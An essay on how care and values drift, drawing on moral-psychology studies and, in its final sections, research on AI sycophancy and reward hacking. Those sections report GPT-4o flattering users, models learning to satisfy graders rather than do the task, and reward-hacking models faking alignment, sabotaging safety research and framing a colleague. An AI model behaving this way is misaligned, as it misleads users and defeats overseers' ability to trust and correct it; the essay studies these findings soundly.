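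Some people say their moral objections came before they left their religion. Hinduism Today's *Why Do Some People Stay in Their Religion and Others Leave* (2025) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 8,937 American adults in May 2025. Among those who had left their childhood religion, 38% cited its social and political teachings as a reason, 34% cited scandals involving religious leaders and 29% cited its treatment of women. PsyPost's *Millennials are abandoning organized religion* describes a woman called Daniela, whose wish to include everyone increasingly clashed with her church's doctrines. She rejected organised religion but kept believing in something beyond herself. People may remember their reasons for leaving as more flattering than they were, but the surveys that began before anyone left also suggest that values changed early.

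An attachment built from ordinary rewards can help to cause an ontological shift instead of being destroyed by one. Suppose a man's church teaches that his gay brother is damned. His love for his brother grew from thirty years of shared jokes, meals and quarrels, and did not depend on the god. He may first doubt the teaching, then the church, and eventually the god. Less admirable motives can have the same effect. In Hui's study, people who left the faith valued power and pleasure more than those who stayed, and a man who wants to cheat his business partner also has a reason to stop believing that a god is watching.

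## Changes in who counts morally

A person's moral circle is the set of beings whose interests she counts for their own sake. It can change, as when a man leaves his church for his brother's sake and stops counting his god's wishes. Societies make similar changes, usually over generations. Optimists hold that people's moral circles have grown for centuries. If they are right, human care tends to last and spread once it has formed. But people also drop beings from their circles, and some experiments suggest that one overheard remark can lead people to treat others much worse.

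### Widening and narrowing

The historian William Lecky wrote in 1869 that "at one time the benevolent affections embrace merely the family". He thought they then spread to a class, a nation, a coalition of nations, all of humanity and finally animals. The philosopher Peter Singer put this passage at the front of *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He argues that natural selection gave people some concern for relatives and for partners who return favours, and that reasoning extended it. Someone who defends her conduct to her neighbours has to give reasons they can accept, so "it benefits me" is not enough. Once she grants that her interests count for no more than her neighbour's, she will find it hard to explain why her tribe's should count for more than another tribe's. Supporters of the idea that moral concern has expanded cite the abolition of slavery, votes for women and laws against cruelty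 to animals.

In *The Narrowing Circle*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern replies that this history leaves out everyone whom people have stopped counting. Herodotus tells of a messenger who met the god Pan on the road. Pan complained that the messenger's city was neglecting him, and the city made amends. Greek and Roman families held land partly because their ancestors' tombs stood on it, and rich people paid for prayers meant to continue forever. Modern courts often refuse to enforce such permanent bequests, and Europeans have ground Egyptian mummies into paint. Gwern also mentions prisoners. The US Justice Department estimated that 216,000 people suffered sexual abuse in American detention in 2008, and television comedies joke about such abuse.

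Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis's argument that the English made no moral advance when they stopped executing witches, because they no longer believe that witches exist. Lewis compares them to a man who sets no mousetraps because he thinks his house has no mice, which doesn't make him humane. If Lewis is right, people who stopped sacrificing to Pan when they stopped believing in him did not become less caring. Neither the optimists' example of witches nor Gwern's example of gods would then show a change in how much people care.

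Some simple arithmetic separates the possible causes of such changes. Suppose the concern that a woman shows for pigs is

*C* = *w* · *m* · *a*.

Here *m* is the probability she gives to pigs having minds, and *a* is the share of relevant occasions on which she thinks of them. The weight *w* is how much she would do for a pig if she were certain of its mind and had it in view. At first, *w* is 9, *m* is 0.9 and *a* is 0.6. Any of the three can then fall by two-thirds:

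| What changed | *w* | *m* | *a* | Concern shown | After good evidence that pigs have minds | After regular reminders of pigs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 4.86 | 4.86 | 4.86 |
| Belief | 9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.62 | 4.86 | 1.62 |
| Attention | 9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 4.86 |
| Value | 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 |

The last three women treat pigs equally badly, and nobody could tell them apart by what they buy. But evidence or a reminder would fully restore the concern of two of them, and only the third has lost some of the care itself. Anyone who calls care fragile because behaviour changed is assuming that everyone is like the third woman.

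By this test, the loss of concern for the gods on Gwern's list is mostly a change of belief. The dead are a mixed case. Most people in Western countries no longer think that ancestors need food, which is a change of belief, but a court that sets aside a dead man's wishes also gives those wishes less weight. Prisoners are the most troubling case. Nobody doubts that they have minds, so people must treat them as they do because walls keep them out of sight or because they think prisoners deserve less.

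Behaviour can also change while all three factors stay the same. The United States has executed no one for treason in decades. Gwern attributes this to the country's safety, since a modern traitor could hardly hand it to an invader. The forum summary *The Narrowing Circle (Gwern)* asks whether people have become more moral or just face fewer hard tests. Harm can also grow without any loss of concern. *The Moral Circle is not a Circle* points out that factory farming probably did not shrink the moral circle, because farmed animals were already well outside it.

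### Family, fish and murderers

Singer treated each being as either inside or outside the circle, but psychologists now measure degrees of concern. On the Moral Expansiveness Scale, people sort 30 entries into four zones. Entries in the inner circle, for those whose welfare the person feels obliged to ensure, score 3. Entries in the outer circle score 2, those in the fringes score 1, and those outside the boundary score 0. Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2018) tested and shortened the scale in *Moral expansiveness short form*.

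Americans who took the full scale gave family and friends an average of 2.90, members of their own group 2.06 and outsiders 1.54. Intelligent animals such as chimpanzees got 1.30, plants 1.05, and villains such as murderers and terrorists 0.46. *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* reports a similar order, from family through foreigners to murderers, in four studies of Chinese participants. People evidently rank others by more than their minds, since the Americans rated plants, which almost certainly have no minds, above murderers and terrorists.

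The scale's scores are only moderately stable. When 307 people took a ten-item version twice, five weeks apart, their scores correlated at 0.61. Some of the change is measurement error. Dividing 0.61 by the items' agreement with one another in an earlier sample, 0.84, gives a rough estimate of about 0.73 for the stability of the underlying attitude. Crimston and colleagues suggest that people's answers also depend partly on context. The full version correlates only weakly, at 0.24, with people's stated willingness to die to save others. In *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, two groups of real altruists scored higher than ordinary people, which is some better evidence that the answers mean something.

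People who care about a wider circle of others do not necessarily care more overall. Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, compared American liberals and conservatives, along with some people from other countries, in seven studies. Among about 13,000 volunteers, conservatism correlated at −0.41 with valuing peace and equality for the whole world and at 0.46 with valuing national security. Its correlation with love of family was tiny, at 0.065. In a later study, 131 people divided a fixed number of "moral units" among 16 groups, from immediate family to everything in existence, and conservatives gave a larger share to humans than liberals did (*r* = 0.32).

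A fixed budget forces people to take from one group to give to another, so the researchers let another 263 people hand out as many units as they liked. Conservatives still gave humans a somewhat larger share (*r* = 0.14), but the total was almost unrelated to politics (*r* = 0.04). Waytz and colleagues conclude that liberals and conservatives have the same amount of concern but distribute it differently. The moral circle could therefore widen over the centuries without any growth in total concern, if people shifted some of their concern from relatives to strangers.

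Differences between countries are small. Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2023), in *Moral expansiveness around the world*, gave the full scale to 6,665 people at universities in dozens of countries. The average score was 45.93 out of 90, and the country a person lived in explained only about 4% of the variation. People who trusted others less, or who thought their society's moral fabric was breaking down, had smaller moral circles. A country's actual income inequality made no detectable difference. Most participants were about 21, and students from different countries may be more alike than older people are.

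### Two centuries of books

Lecky's contemporaries never took the scale, so researchers have looked for evidence of their moral concern in books. Jetter (2024), in *On the Post-Enlightenment Evolution of Moral Universalism*, counted moral words in 15 million books in English, French, Spanish, German and Italian. He subtracted the frequency of words about loyalty and authority from the frequency of words about care and fairness. Between the first decade of the 19th century and the last decade of the 20th, the difference fell by two to three standard deviations in all five languages, though it had begun to recover in most of them.

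Jetter measured each language against its own ups and downs, so even a slight decline can look like a collapse. Any series that declined in a perfectly straight line for two centuries would fall by about 3.3 standard deviations between its first and last decades, however small the decline. His result therefore shows a persistent trend but gives little indication of its size. Another of his findings raises a difficulty for Singer's explanation. Words about cause and effect, which Jetter uses as a sign of reasoning, became more common along with both kinds of moral language, so reasoning may serve loyalty to one's group as readily as concern for everyone.

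Leach, Kitchin and Sutton (2023), in *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment*, used English books to reach the opposite conclusion. They represented each word as a direction in an abstract space, where words used in similar contexts point in similar directions. They then measured whether 84 words, such as "sister", "foreigner", "dog" and "river", were closer to words like "care" and "sympathy" or to words like "neglect" and "indifference". From the 1830s to the 1990s, the 84 words moved modestly towards concern (β = 0.12). Words for marginalised people moved further than those for relatives and allies.

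Both results can be true. Suppose a thousand pages from 1850 contain 100 words of concern, 90 about relatives and 10 about strangers. A thousand pages from 1990 contain 60 words of concern, 36 about relatives and 24 about strangers. Writers came to express less concern, as Jetter found, but directed more of it at outsiders, as Leach and colleagues found. Neither method takes meaning into account. A reformer who writes about "neglected children" is showing concern, but the second method counts "neglected" as a word of indifference.

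Opinion surveys cover a shorter period but record what people say they think. In *Global directions of change in moral norms*, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) tracked answers to 33 moral questions in up to 94 societies, mostly since the 1980s. The odds that a person finds homosexuality justifiable rose by a factor of about 1.9 per decade. At that rate, acceptance in a country would rise from 20% to about 32% in ten years. The researchers think arguments cause such changes. In their theory, nearly everyone responds to arguments about harm, fairness and freedom, but only some people respond to arguments about loyalty, authority and purity. A view supported by more of the widely shared arguments should therefore slowly become more common everywhere. The theory predicted the direction and speed of change fairly well (*r* = 0.63).

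The clearest exception was a question about who counts morally, which asked whether immigrants should have the same rights as citizens. Arguments about fairness strongly favour equal rights, but the odds of a person supporting them fell by about a fifth per decade in 25 countries. In a smaller set of countries that the researchers had chosen in advance, the fall was too uncertain to distinguish from no change. Even so, the surveys do not show moral concern expanding to all groups at once.

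### An overheard insult

Concern can also change within minutes. In 1975, Albert Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson had male students supervise groups of strangers who were supposedly making decisions in another room. The students punished bad decisions with electric shocks, choosing an intensity from 1 to 10, though nobody actually received the shocks. Before they began, some students overheard an assistant describe the strangers as perceptive and understanding. Others heard that they were an animalistic, rotten bunch, and the rest heard no description. Students who heard the insult chose shocks more than twice as strong as students who heard the praise did, and those who heard no description fell in between.

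The remark is unlikely to have convinced the students that the strangers could not feel pain. It described the strangers as bad as well as less than human, so it may have led the students to give them less moral weight, as people do with murderers. The students also knew nothing else about the strangers, and the same insult about a close friend would probably have had less effect. The praise shows that a remark can raise concern as quickly as it can lower it.

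Webber (2014) notes that features of the earlier studies make it uncertain whether dehumanisation causes violence, and tests this with experiments on killing insects. *Denying Humanness to Others* reports two experiments in which violent video games led players to see others as less human, which seemed to make them more aggressive. But cruelty does not always involve denying that the victim has a mind, since a guard who humiliates a prisoner relies on the prisoner having feelings to hurt.

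Eating meat is a better example of a change in belief. Brock Bastian and colleagues reported in 2012 that people attribute less of a mind to the animals they consider edible (*r* = −0.42). This could be because people avoid eating clever animals, so the researchers also varied what people expected to happen. Participants shown a picture of a cow or a sheep in a field rated its mental abilities lower if they had read that it was going to slaughter than if they had read that it would move to another field to graze. In a further experiment, people rated the animal's mind lower when they expected to eat beef or lamb shortly afterwards than when they expected to eat an apple.

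Tyler Jacobs, Gilad Feldman and colleagues repeated the first two studies with about 1,000 people in a paper published in 2024. The correlation was almost the same, and reading about slaughter lowered the ratings by 0.30 standard deviations, compared with 0.40 originally. The effect is therefore real but fairly small. Reading that a sheep will be slaughtered gives no information about its mind, so the participants had no factual reason to change their belief. In the formula, *m* fell because a high *m* would have made eating meat unpleasant. Denying the sheep a mind does not help it, but it is evidence that the participants cared, since they would have had no reason to do so if *w* had been zero.

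Outside the laboratory too, people who are more willing to imagine other minds have broader moral concern, according to *Nature Relatedness as an Orientation in Moral Psychology*. Learning where meat comes from may also change how adolescents think about animals. *The association between eating behaviour and moral views on animals* interprets its results this way, but it compared people of different ages at one time and did not follow anyone as they learned.

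### Five ways to feel nothing

Byrnes's theory explains why these changes can happen so quickly. In *Social drives 1*, he lists five ways in which the circuit behind Sympathy Reward can fail to respond to suffering:

| How sympathy fails | Example | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| She does not think about the sufferer | She turns off the news | Attention |
| She thinks about him, but not as a person | She sees only his deformity, not his face | Attention, or a gut sense that he has no mind |
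| She sees him as an enemy | His side has bombed her city | Weight, which becomes negative |
| She sees him as unimportant | He is a beggar she passes every day | Weight, which shrinks |
| She thinks he is doing well | She assumes the factory workers are content | Belief about how he is |

The enemy setting can do the most damage, because it makes an enemy's pain feel good. *Beyond the Expanding Circle* observes that people have sometimes given enemy soldiers and plagues of insects a negative moral weight, treating their destruction as good in itself. In a Gallup poll in December 1944, 13% of Americans wanted to kill all the Japanese after the war. Within a generation, the two countries were close allies. On Byrnes's theory, Americans need not have acquired a new value when the Japanese became enemies or when they became allies. Americans could have wanted good things for people on their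 side throughout, and changed their minds about who those people were.

Byrnes also thinks that people cause these failures themselves, to escape the discomfort of sympathy without having to help. A woman who sees a man suffering may look away, or find herself thinking that he is dangerous, brought it on himself or is used to it. Laura Shaw, Daniel Batson and Matthew Todd tested this in 1994 by offering students a choice between a moving and a more factual version of a homeless man's story. Students who knew that they would later have a chance to help him, and that helping would take a lot of time, were less likely to choose the moving version.

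Looking away from a suffering friend is easy, but people enjoy seeing themselves as compassionate, and Byrnes suggests that anxiety also pulls their attention back to a problem involuntarily. He adds that love, and a general drive to think about and spend time with other people, may keep their attention on the friend. These forces are strongest for people they know, so care for strangers is less protected.

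### Former vegetarians and former donors

People who give up a moral habit seem to be good evidence that care fades. In 2014, Faunalytics, an American organisation that studies attitudes to animals, surveyed more than 11,000 adults. About 2% were vegetarian or vegan, and about 10% had been in the past. Roughly five out of six people who had ever given up meat had therefore gone back to it, and a third of those who went back did so within three months.

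Most former vegetarians may never have given up meat for the animals' sake. Health was the only reason that a majority of them gave, at 58%, whereas 68% of current vegetarians mentioned protecting animals. If people gave up meat for their health, their return to it doesn't show that they stopped caring about animals. More than a third of the former vegetarians were also interested in trying again. But people who have gone back to meat may prefer to remember that they gave it up only for their health, so a survey that asks for reasons afterwards probably underestimates how many once cared about animals. Bastian's experiments suggest that they may also come to think less of pigs' minds. To settle the matter, researchers would have to measure concern for animals before people gave up meat, while they went without it and after they went back.

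Charities lose supporters even faster. Fewer than half of the people who give to a typical American charity in one year give to it again the next, and only about one in five first-time donors do. In 2001, Adrian Sargeant, who studies fundraising, asked lapsed donors why they had stopped giving. About half of the Americans among them said they could no longer afford to give. More than a third had come to think other causes more deserving, and nearly a fifth did not remember having given at all.

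Donors who gave the first answer have less money but don't necessarily care less. Those who gave the second may care as much as ever about people in need, but have changed their view of who needs help most or who provides it best. Those who forgot their gift probably never cared much about the charity, and may have given to please whoever asked. A retention figure counts all of them as losses, so it doesn't show how many people stopped caring about the children or whales they once paid to help. That share is probably much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

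### Seeing a change coming

Turner expects people to foresee and avoid threats to their values, as his diamond robot does. He defines value drift as a substantial shift, caused by rewards, in the balance among the shards active in everyday life. His simplest real example is cocaine, which gives an enormous reward. A father who predicts that the drug would make him neglect his children has a reason to refuse it, and that reason comes from the concern for them that the drug would weaken.

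In principle, people could protect themselves from corrupting rewards even without controlling what happens to them. Turner imagines a kidnapper who tries to corrupt a captive by stimulating her reward circuits. Credit assignment can strengthen only the thoughts she is having, so if she could vividly imagine that she was saving a puppy, the rewards would make her kinder. Turner admits that people can't really do this. A commenter added that it could work only against rare and predictable rewards, since someone who constantly pretended to be elsewhere would be useless. Turner tries a mild version himself. When a friend praises his writing, he dwells on the careful thinking that earned the praise, because he has a hunch that the reward will then strengthen the thinking and not his appetite for compliments.

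Turner's best example shows how resistance can fail. Alice, an atheist, is dating Rick, who is religious. She has come to want Rick to be happy and to approve of her, and he would be happier if she converted. She would reject a plan to change her beliefs for his sake. But she finds other reasons to go to church with him: it is respectful, it might be interesting, and she can always leave. The services and Rick's pleasure reward her for going, and eventually she believes. In Turner's account, her wish to please Rick led her to convert and obscured that purpose, so the values that would have made her refuse did not stop her.

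One commenter doubted that a wish could hide anything, since all of Alice's values draw on the same predictions about what will happen. Turner conceded that he was unsure how it would work, but suggested that some planning may happen below awareness. Another commenter thought that no plan was necessary, because each small step could be compatible with all her values even if the steps together were not. For example, if a woman resisted only changes that she expected to weaken one of her values by 5% or more, 35 successive reductions of 2% would leave her with less than half of that value without her resisting any of them.

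Pledges show that some people expect to drift. Members of Giving What We Can promise to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities for the rest of their working lives, and someone certain of her future generosity would have little need to promise. But people also promise because it is easier than giving now. Anna Breman reported in 2011 that when a charity asked its monthly donors to raise their gifts starting in two months, the increase was about a third larger than when it asked them to start immediately. A pledge also mainly secures the payments, so a member could pay every month for thirty years while thinking less and less about the people who receive the money.

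Choosing one's company probably protects concern better, because friends provide new rewards for it. In the 1930s, the psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied women from mostly wealthy, conservative families at Bennington College in Vermont, where the teachers were liberal. Many became more liberal during their studies. Some 25 years later, most had kept their new views, which Newcomb attributed partly to the liberal husbands and friends they had chosen. Former vegetarians in the Faunalytics survey fit the same pattern, since 84% had not been active in any vegetarian group and many disliked standing out. But the Bennington study also counts against Turner's claim, because the students' conservative values did not stop them from changing. People may just choose friends who help them keep whatever values they happen to hold when they are old enough to choose.

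People can also use foresight to avoid caring for others. James Andreoni, Justin Rao and Hannah Trachtman placed Salvation Army collectors outside a supermarket with two main entrances before Christmas. When a collector at one door asked people to give, about a third of the shoppers who would have used that door avoided it. They correctly foresaw that a direct request would move them to give, or make them feel bad if they refused. Shoppers who felt nothing for the poor and did not mind being seen to refuse could have walked straight past. So Turner is right that people predict what will influence them and steer around it, but a wish to keep their money can motivate this just as well as concern for strangers can.

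### Drift as progress

A mind that foresaw and resisted every change in its values could never improve them. A slaveholder in 1800 could have prevented value drift very effectively by avoiding abolitionists, marrying into another slaveholding family and raising his children to think as he did. Turner accepts this point and gives the example of an angry man who takes anger management classes because he wants to change. He adds that an AI with some good values might also seek out situations that strengthen them.

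It is difficult to say which changes are improvements without favouring one side. If we judge by a person's earlier values, a slaveholder may reject abolition even when he knows all the facts, since many slaveholders knew that slaves had minds. If we judge by the later values, almost any change counts as an improvement. Alice is glad that she converted, and the former vegetarian enjoys eating meat. Gwern raises a related puzzle for people who think they can see where morality is heading. If they already know what their descendants will rightly condemn, they have no excuse for waiting to stop doing it. In Gwern's example, Thomas Jefferson surely saw that slavery was on its way out and kept his slaves anyway.

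*Beyond the Expanding Circle* argues that moral concern can spread too far, so the size of the circle can't settle the matter either. Byrnes's examples are a campaign for the welfare of teddy bears and the engineer Blake Lemoine's efforts on behalf of LaMDA, a Google language model he believed was sentient.

Changes in who counts morally are easiest to defend when they come from better beliefs. A farmer who watches his pigs solve puzzles and then treats them more gently is applying a value he already had, so his earlier self would have little reason to object. Changes in how much moral weight we give someone are harder to judge. For example, a Roman woman who brought food to her father's tomb would be horrified by how rarely most people today visit a grave. She was wrong that he needed the food, but no discovery has shown that she was wrong to think she owed him something after his death.

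## AI systems rewarded by human approval

Researchers can test the argument from human care on language models in a way they cannot test it on people, because a model's developers chose its rewards and know what they were. Nobody can list the rewards that taught a Roman woman to honour her dead father, for example. Many developers reward a model partly according to whether people like its answers. Approval usually goes with what is good for the user, as a smile usually goes with happiness, but a trainer can observe only the approval. If reward readily attaches to latent variables, a model trained this way might learn to do what is good for its users, but it might also learn only to please them.

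### Four days of flattery

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in the chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and telling them what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

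OpenAI starts with a network that has learned to predict text, and trains it on examples of good answers written by people or by existing models. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory of its users and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

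Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a user describes a rash plan to leave her job, and the two signals score two possible answers from 0 to 1:

| Answer | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | Total if thumbs count for 20% | Total if thumbs count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the risks | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Praises the plan | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Training favours the candid answer until users' thumbs ratings make up 37.5% of the total reward, and favours praise beyond that. Where a good answer also pleases the user, the weighting of these ratings hardly matters, so a model could become much more flattering without doing any worse on mathematics or coding.

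OpenAI's checks did not stop the release of the sycophantic version. It did well on the standard tests, but none of them tracked sycophancy. A small group of users tried it and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. The user trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it measured approval, as did the new reward signal.

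By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in its first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret an answer they liked at first. But satisfaction is still a form of approval, and someone who never discovers that advice was bad may stay satisfied with it. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers it risky to use thumbs-up data at all, because he doubts that anyone understands all the ways it can go wrong.

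OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. Its account describes no experiment in which it removed only the thumbs signal and retrained the model, so the episode does not prove that a model rewarded by approval learns to seek approval.

### Flattery before approval

Researchers can compare stages of training more cleanly when developers publish a copy of the model from each stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tests three families of small open models after pretraining, after training on example answers, after preference training (in which the model learns from choices between pairs of answers), and at the end of training.

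They used three tests of sycophancy. In one, a user disputes a correct answer about mathematics or medicine, and the model may give it up. In another, the user describes her beliefs and asks which side of an argument the model supports. The third asks for personal advice and counts answers that soothe the user, avoid direct guidance or accept a doubtful premise. Averaging the three families gives these scores:

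| Test | After pretraining | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Gives flattering advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training. Perhaps the models learned some of it from human writing, where people often give way to someone who insists, and more from example answers that were always warm.

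This makes approval look less important than it did in the GPT-4o episode. However, the models had only three to eight billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and far larger models may respond differently to preference training. Approval can also influence a model indirectly through its example answers. If an older model trained to please people wrote them, the new model will learn to imitate those answers.

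Human preferences might still push a larger model towards flattery if people reliably preferred it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human choices between answers. They counted agreement as flattery only when the user's claim called for correction. In a collection made by Anthropic, the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which surveyed people in five countries to study how their values differ. Much of the preference for agreement concerned claims that were true.

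The collections diverged most sharply over false or unfounded claims about morals and relationships. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's participants slightly favoured the less agreeable one, by 2.3 points. In the smile calculation, contrast cases produced care for happiness only if the reward depended on happiness rather than on the facial expression. Human judges can evidently supply either kind of reward, depending on who they are and what they are asked to judge.

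Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested two other possible sources of sycophancy. In one test, they trained a small model using rewards from an automated judge. Its rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher when they told the judge to reward values such as empathy and supportiveness, chosen as likely to cause trouble, than when they told it to play those values down. Placing a profile of the user directly before her question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models with no further training and amplifying a tendency to flatter that the models already had.

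These tests mostly judge one answer at a time, whereas a user's long-term good depends on months of conversation. *CoMPASS* (2026) examines whether a model encourages the user to become attached to it over longer exchanges. A model can do this without agreeing to anything false, for example by pressing for a closer emotional bond than the user asked for. The paper also cites a mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues, in which even a perfectly rational user can spiral into delusion if a chatbot keeps agreeing, and warning the user about sycophancy does not reliably prevent it. Among real users, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found small but lasting effects on the typical person, not only on vulnerable people. If so, rewarding an answer that a user enjoys today may make her time with friends slightly less satisfying, a harm that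 her rating of the answer will not capture.

### Labels with mistakes in them

People's ratings are therefore labels with systematic mistakes, since some users reliably approve of answers that are bad for them. Wentworth thinks mistakes like this would ruin Turner's diamond story, in which a robot comes to care about diamonds because trainers reward it for approaching them. Suppose the trainers cannot tell a good glass copy from a diamond. A robot that goes only to real diamonds will miss the rewards for approaching glass, while one that goes to whatever the trainers will take for a diamond will collect every reward. Once the robot's network can represent how the trainers label things, training should strengthen that representation more than the concept of a diamond, because it fits the rewards better.

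Turner's reply depends on the order in which the robot learns. It already has a concept of diamonds from pretraining, but has never seen the trainers hand out a reward. He imagines only 50 to 1,000 rewarded trials at this stage. The early rewards should attach to the concept of a diamond, because it is available and acting on it earns a reward nearly every time. If a trainer occasionally gives a reward by mistake, the robot may pick up a weak and pointless habit, such as turning round near walls, alongside its concern for diamonds. Pope adds that learners seldom work out what produces their rewards. People discovered their own reward circuits by studying neuroscience, not by being rewarded.

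Wentworth answers that the robot only needs to pick up some simple regularity in its trainers' mistakes, which it can do without understanding the trainers. In an early experiment, people judged from video whether a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball, and the hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be holding the ball. Wentworth also thinks Turner exaggerates the head start from pretraining. Pretraining may supply the concept "diamond", but the robot still has to put together something like "move myself towards the diamond", and a rule that exploits a common mistake may be no more complicated than that.

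The value of the head start depends on how quickly a better-fitting rule gains influence. Wentworth expects exponential growth. If care for diamonds starts with 100 times as much influence as a tendency to please the trainers, and every mistaken reward raises that tendency's influence relative to care for diamonds by 10%, the tendency has less than 2% of the total influence after five mistakes. After 50 mistakes it has 54%, and after 100 it has more than 99%. Turner guesses instead that influence grows roughly in proportion to the share of mistaken labels, so a robot with 5% of its labels wrong would still care mostly about diamonds. He agrees that trainers may have to reward carefully in the situations the robot meets, but he hopes they won't have to judge correctly every situation it could imagine.

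Training can also go wrong when every label is correct. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues published an experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game that rewarded an agent for collecting a coin. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin, as *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts. The training lacked a contrast case, a level with the coin somewhere else. Turner could fairly reply that this agent, unlike his robot, had no concept of a coin before training.

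Language models are a harder test of his argument about order, because they learn about graders and how to please them from text before they receive any reward. The promise experiment with OpenAI's o3 compared two points in the same reinforcement learning run. At the earlier point, Højmark and colleagues found that the model broke its promise 40% or 24% of the time, depending on what it believed about the grader, a gap of 16 percentage points. At the later point, the gap was 78 points.

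They found a similar trend across 14 coding tests when they taught the model that graders preferred a different style of code from users or from OpenAI's leaders. As training went on, the model increasingly chose the style the grader preferred. Its preferences changed relatively little in comparisons without a grader, such as users against leaders. One late version answered 4 when asked for a random odd number, after a stray block of data in the request suggested that a grader would reward even numbers.

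Turner seems to be right about the start of this process and Wentworth about where it leads. The earlier model was only moderately sensitive to the grader's supposed wishes, and further rewards made it much more so, so long enough training can evidently overcome a head start. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others, and the run had no safety training, which might have slowed it.

### Cheating with permission

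A reward can also have very different effects depending on what the rewarded behaviour means in its context. The best evidence comes from reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. For example, a program can pass a test by quitting before the test runs. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned such tricks during reinforcement learning on coding tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals, though the coding tasks rewarded only passing the tests.

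Anthropic's most reliable remedy was to add a sentence or two to the training prompts presenting reward hacking as acceptable. The models still cheated but did not go on to misbehave more broadly. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), one of the papers that introduced it, found in four settings that explicitly asking for an unwanted behaviour during training reduced how much of it the model learned.

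Jose and Stastny reproduced Anthropic's result with Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They made the tests for 103 programming problems incorrect, so that cheating was the practical way to pass. They trained some of the models with a prompt that included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". They then tested every model in a range of situations where it could misbehave. In one, the model worked as a trading assistant and could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. Models that had learned to cheat without permission scored clearly worse than before, while those that had learned to cheat with permission behaved about as well as models that had never cheated.

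Both groups took the same kind of action and received the same reward, so the reward alone cannot explain the difference. Credit assignment is a plausible explanation. When a model cheats against its instructions, the computations that produce the cheating may include something like "do what benefits me, whatever they want", and the reward strengthens that too. When the instructions allow cheating, the same reward can strengthen "do what they asked". The toddlers who helped less after receiving a toy may be a human parallel, because the toy seems to have changed what they thought they were doing.

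A second reason, compatible with the first, may lie in the learning rule. Learning depends on a gap between what the learner already expects or does and what earns reward. If the prompt is enough to make the model cheat, training has little left to change in the model's general character. As this explanation predicts, Wichers and colleagues found that a prompt protects better the more strongly it brings out the bad behaviour before training.

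Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the model the same permission as a belief, before it learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find weak spots. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating. Yet when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, overall misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 for models trained on the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

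The researchers think that pretraining had already linked cheating with bad character, and that the documents changed the model's statements without breaking that link. To check this, they wrote other documents claiming that reward hackers tend to judge actions by their consequences, a link the model did not already make. After training on these documents, learning to cheat did make the model reason more about consequences. What a reward strengthens therefore seems to depend partly on associations the learner already has, and a trainer cannot identify them just by asking the learner. But the test used one model and one set of tasks, and much more extensive training on documents might change the associations themselves.

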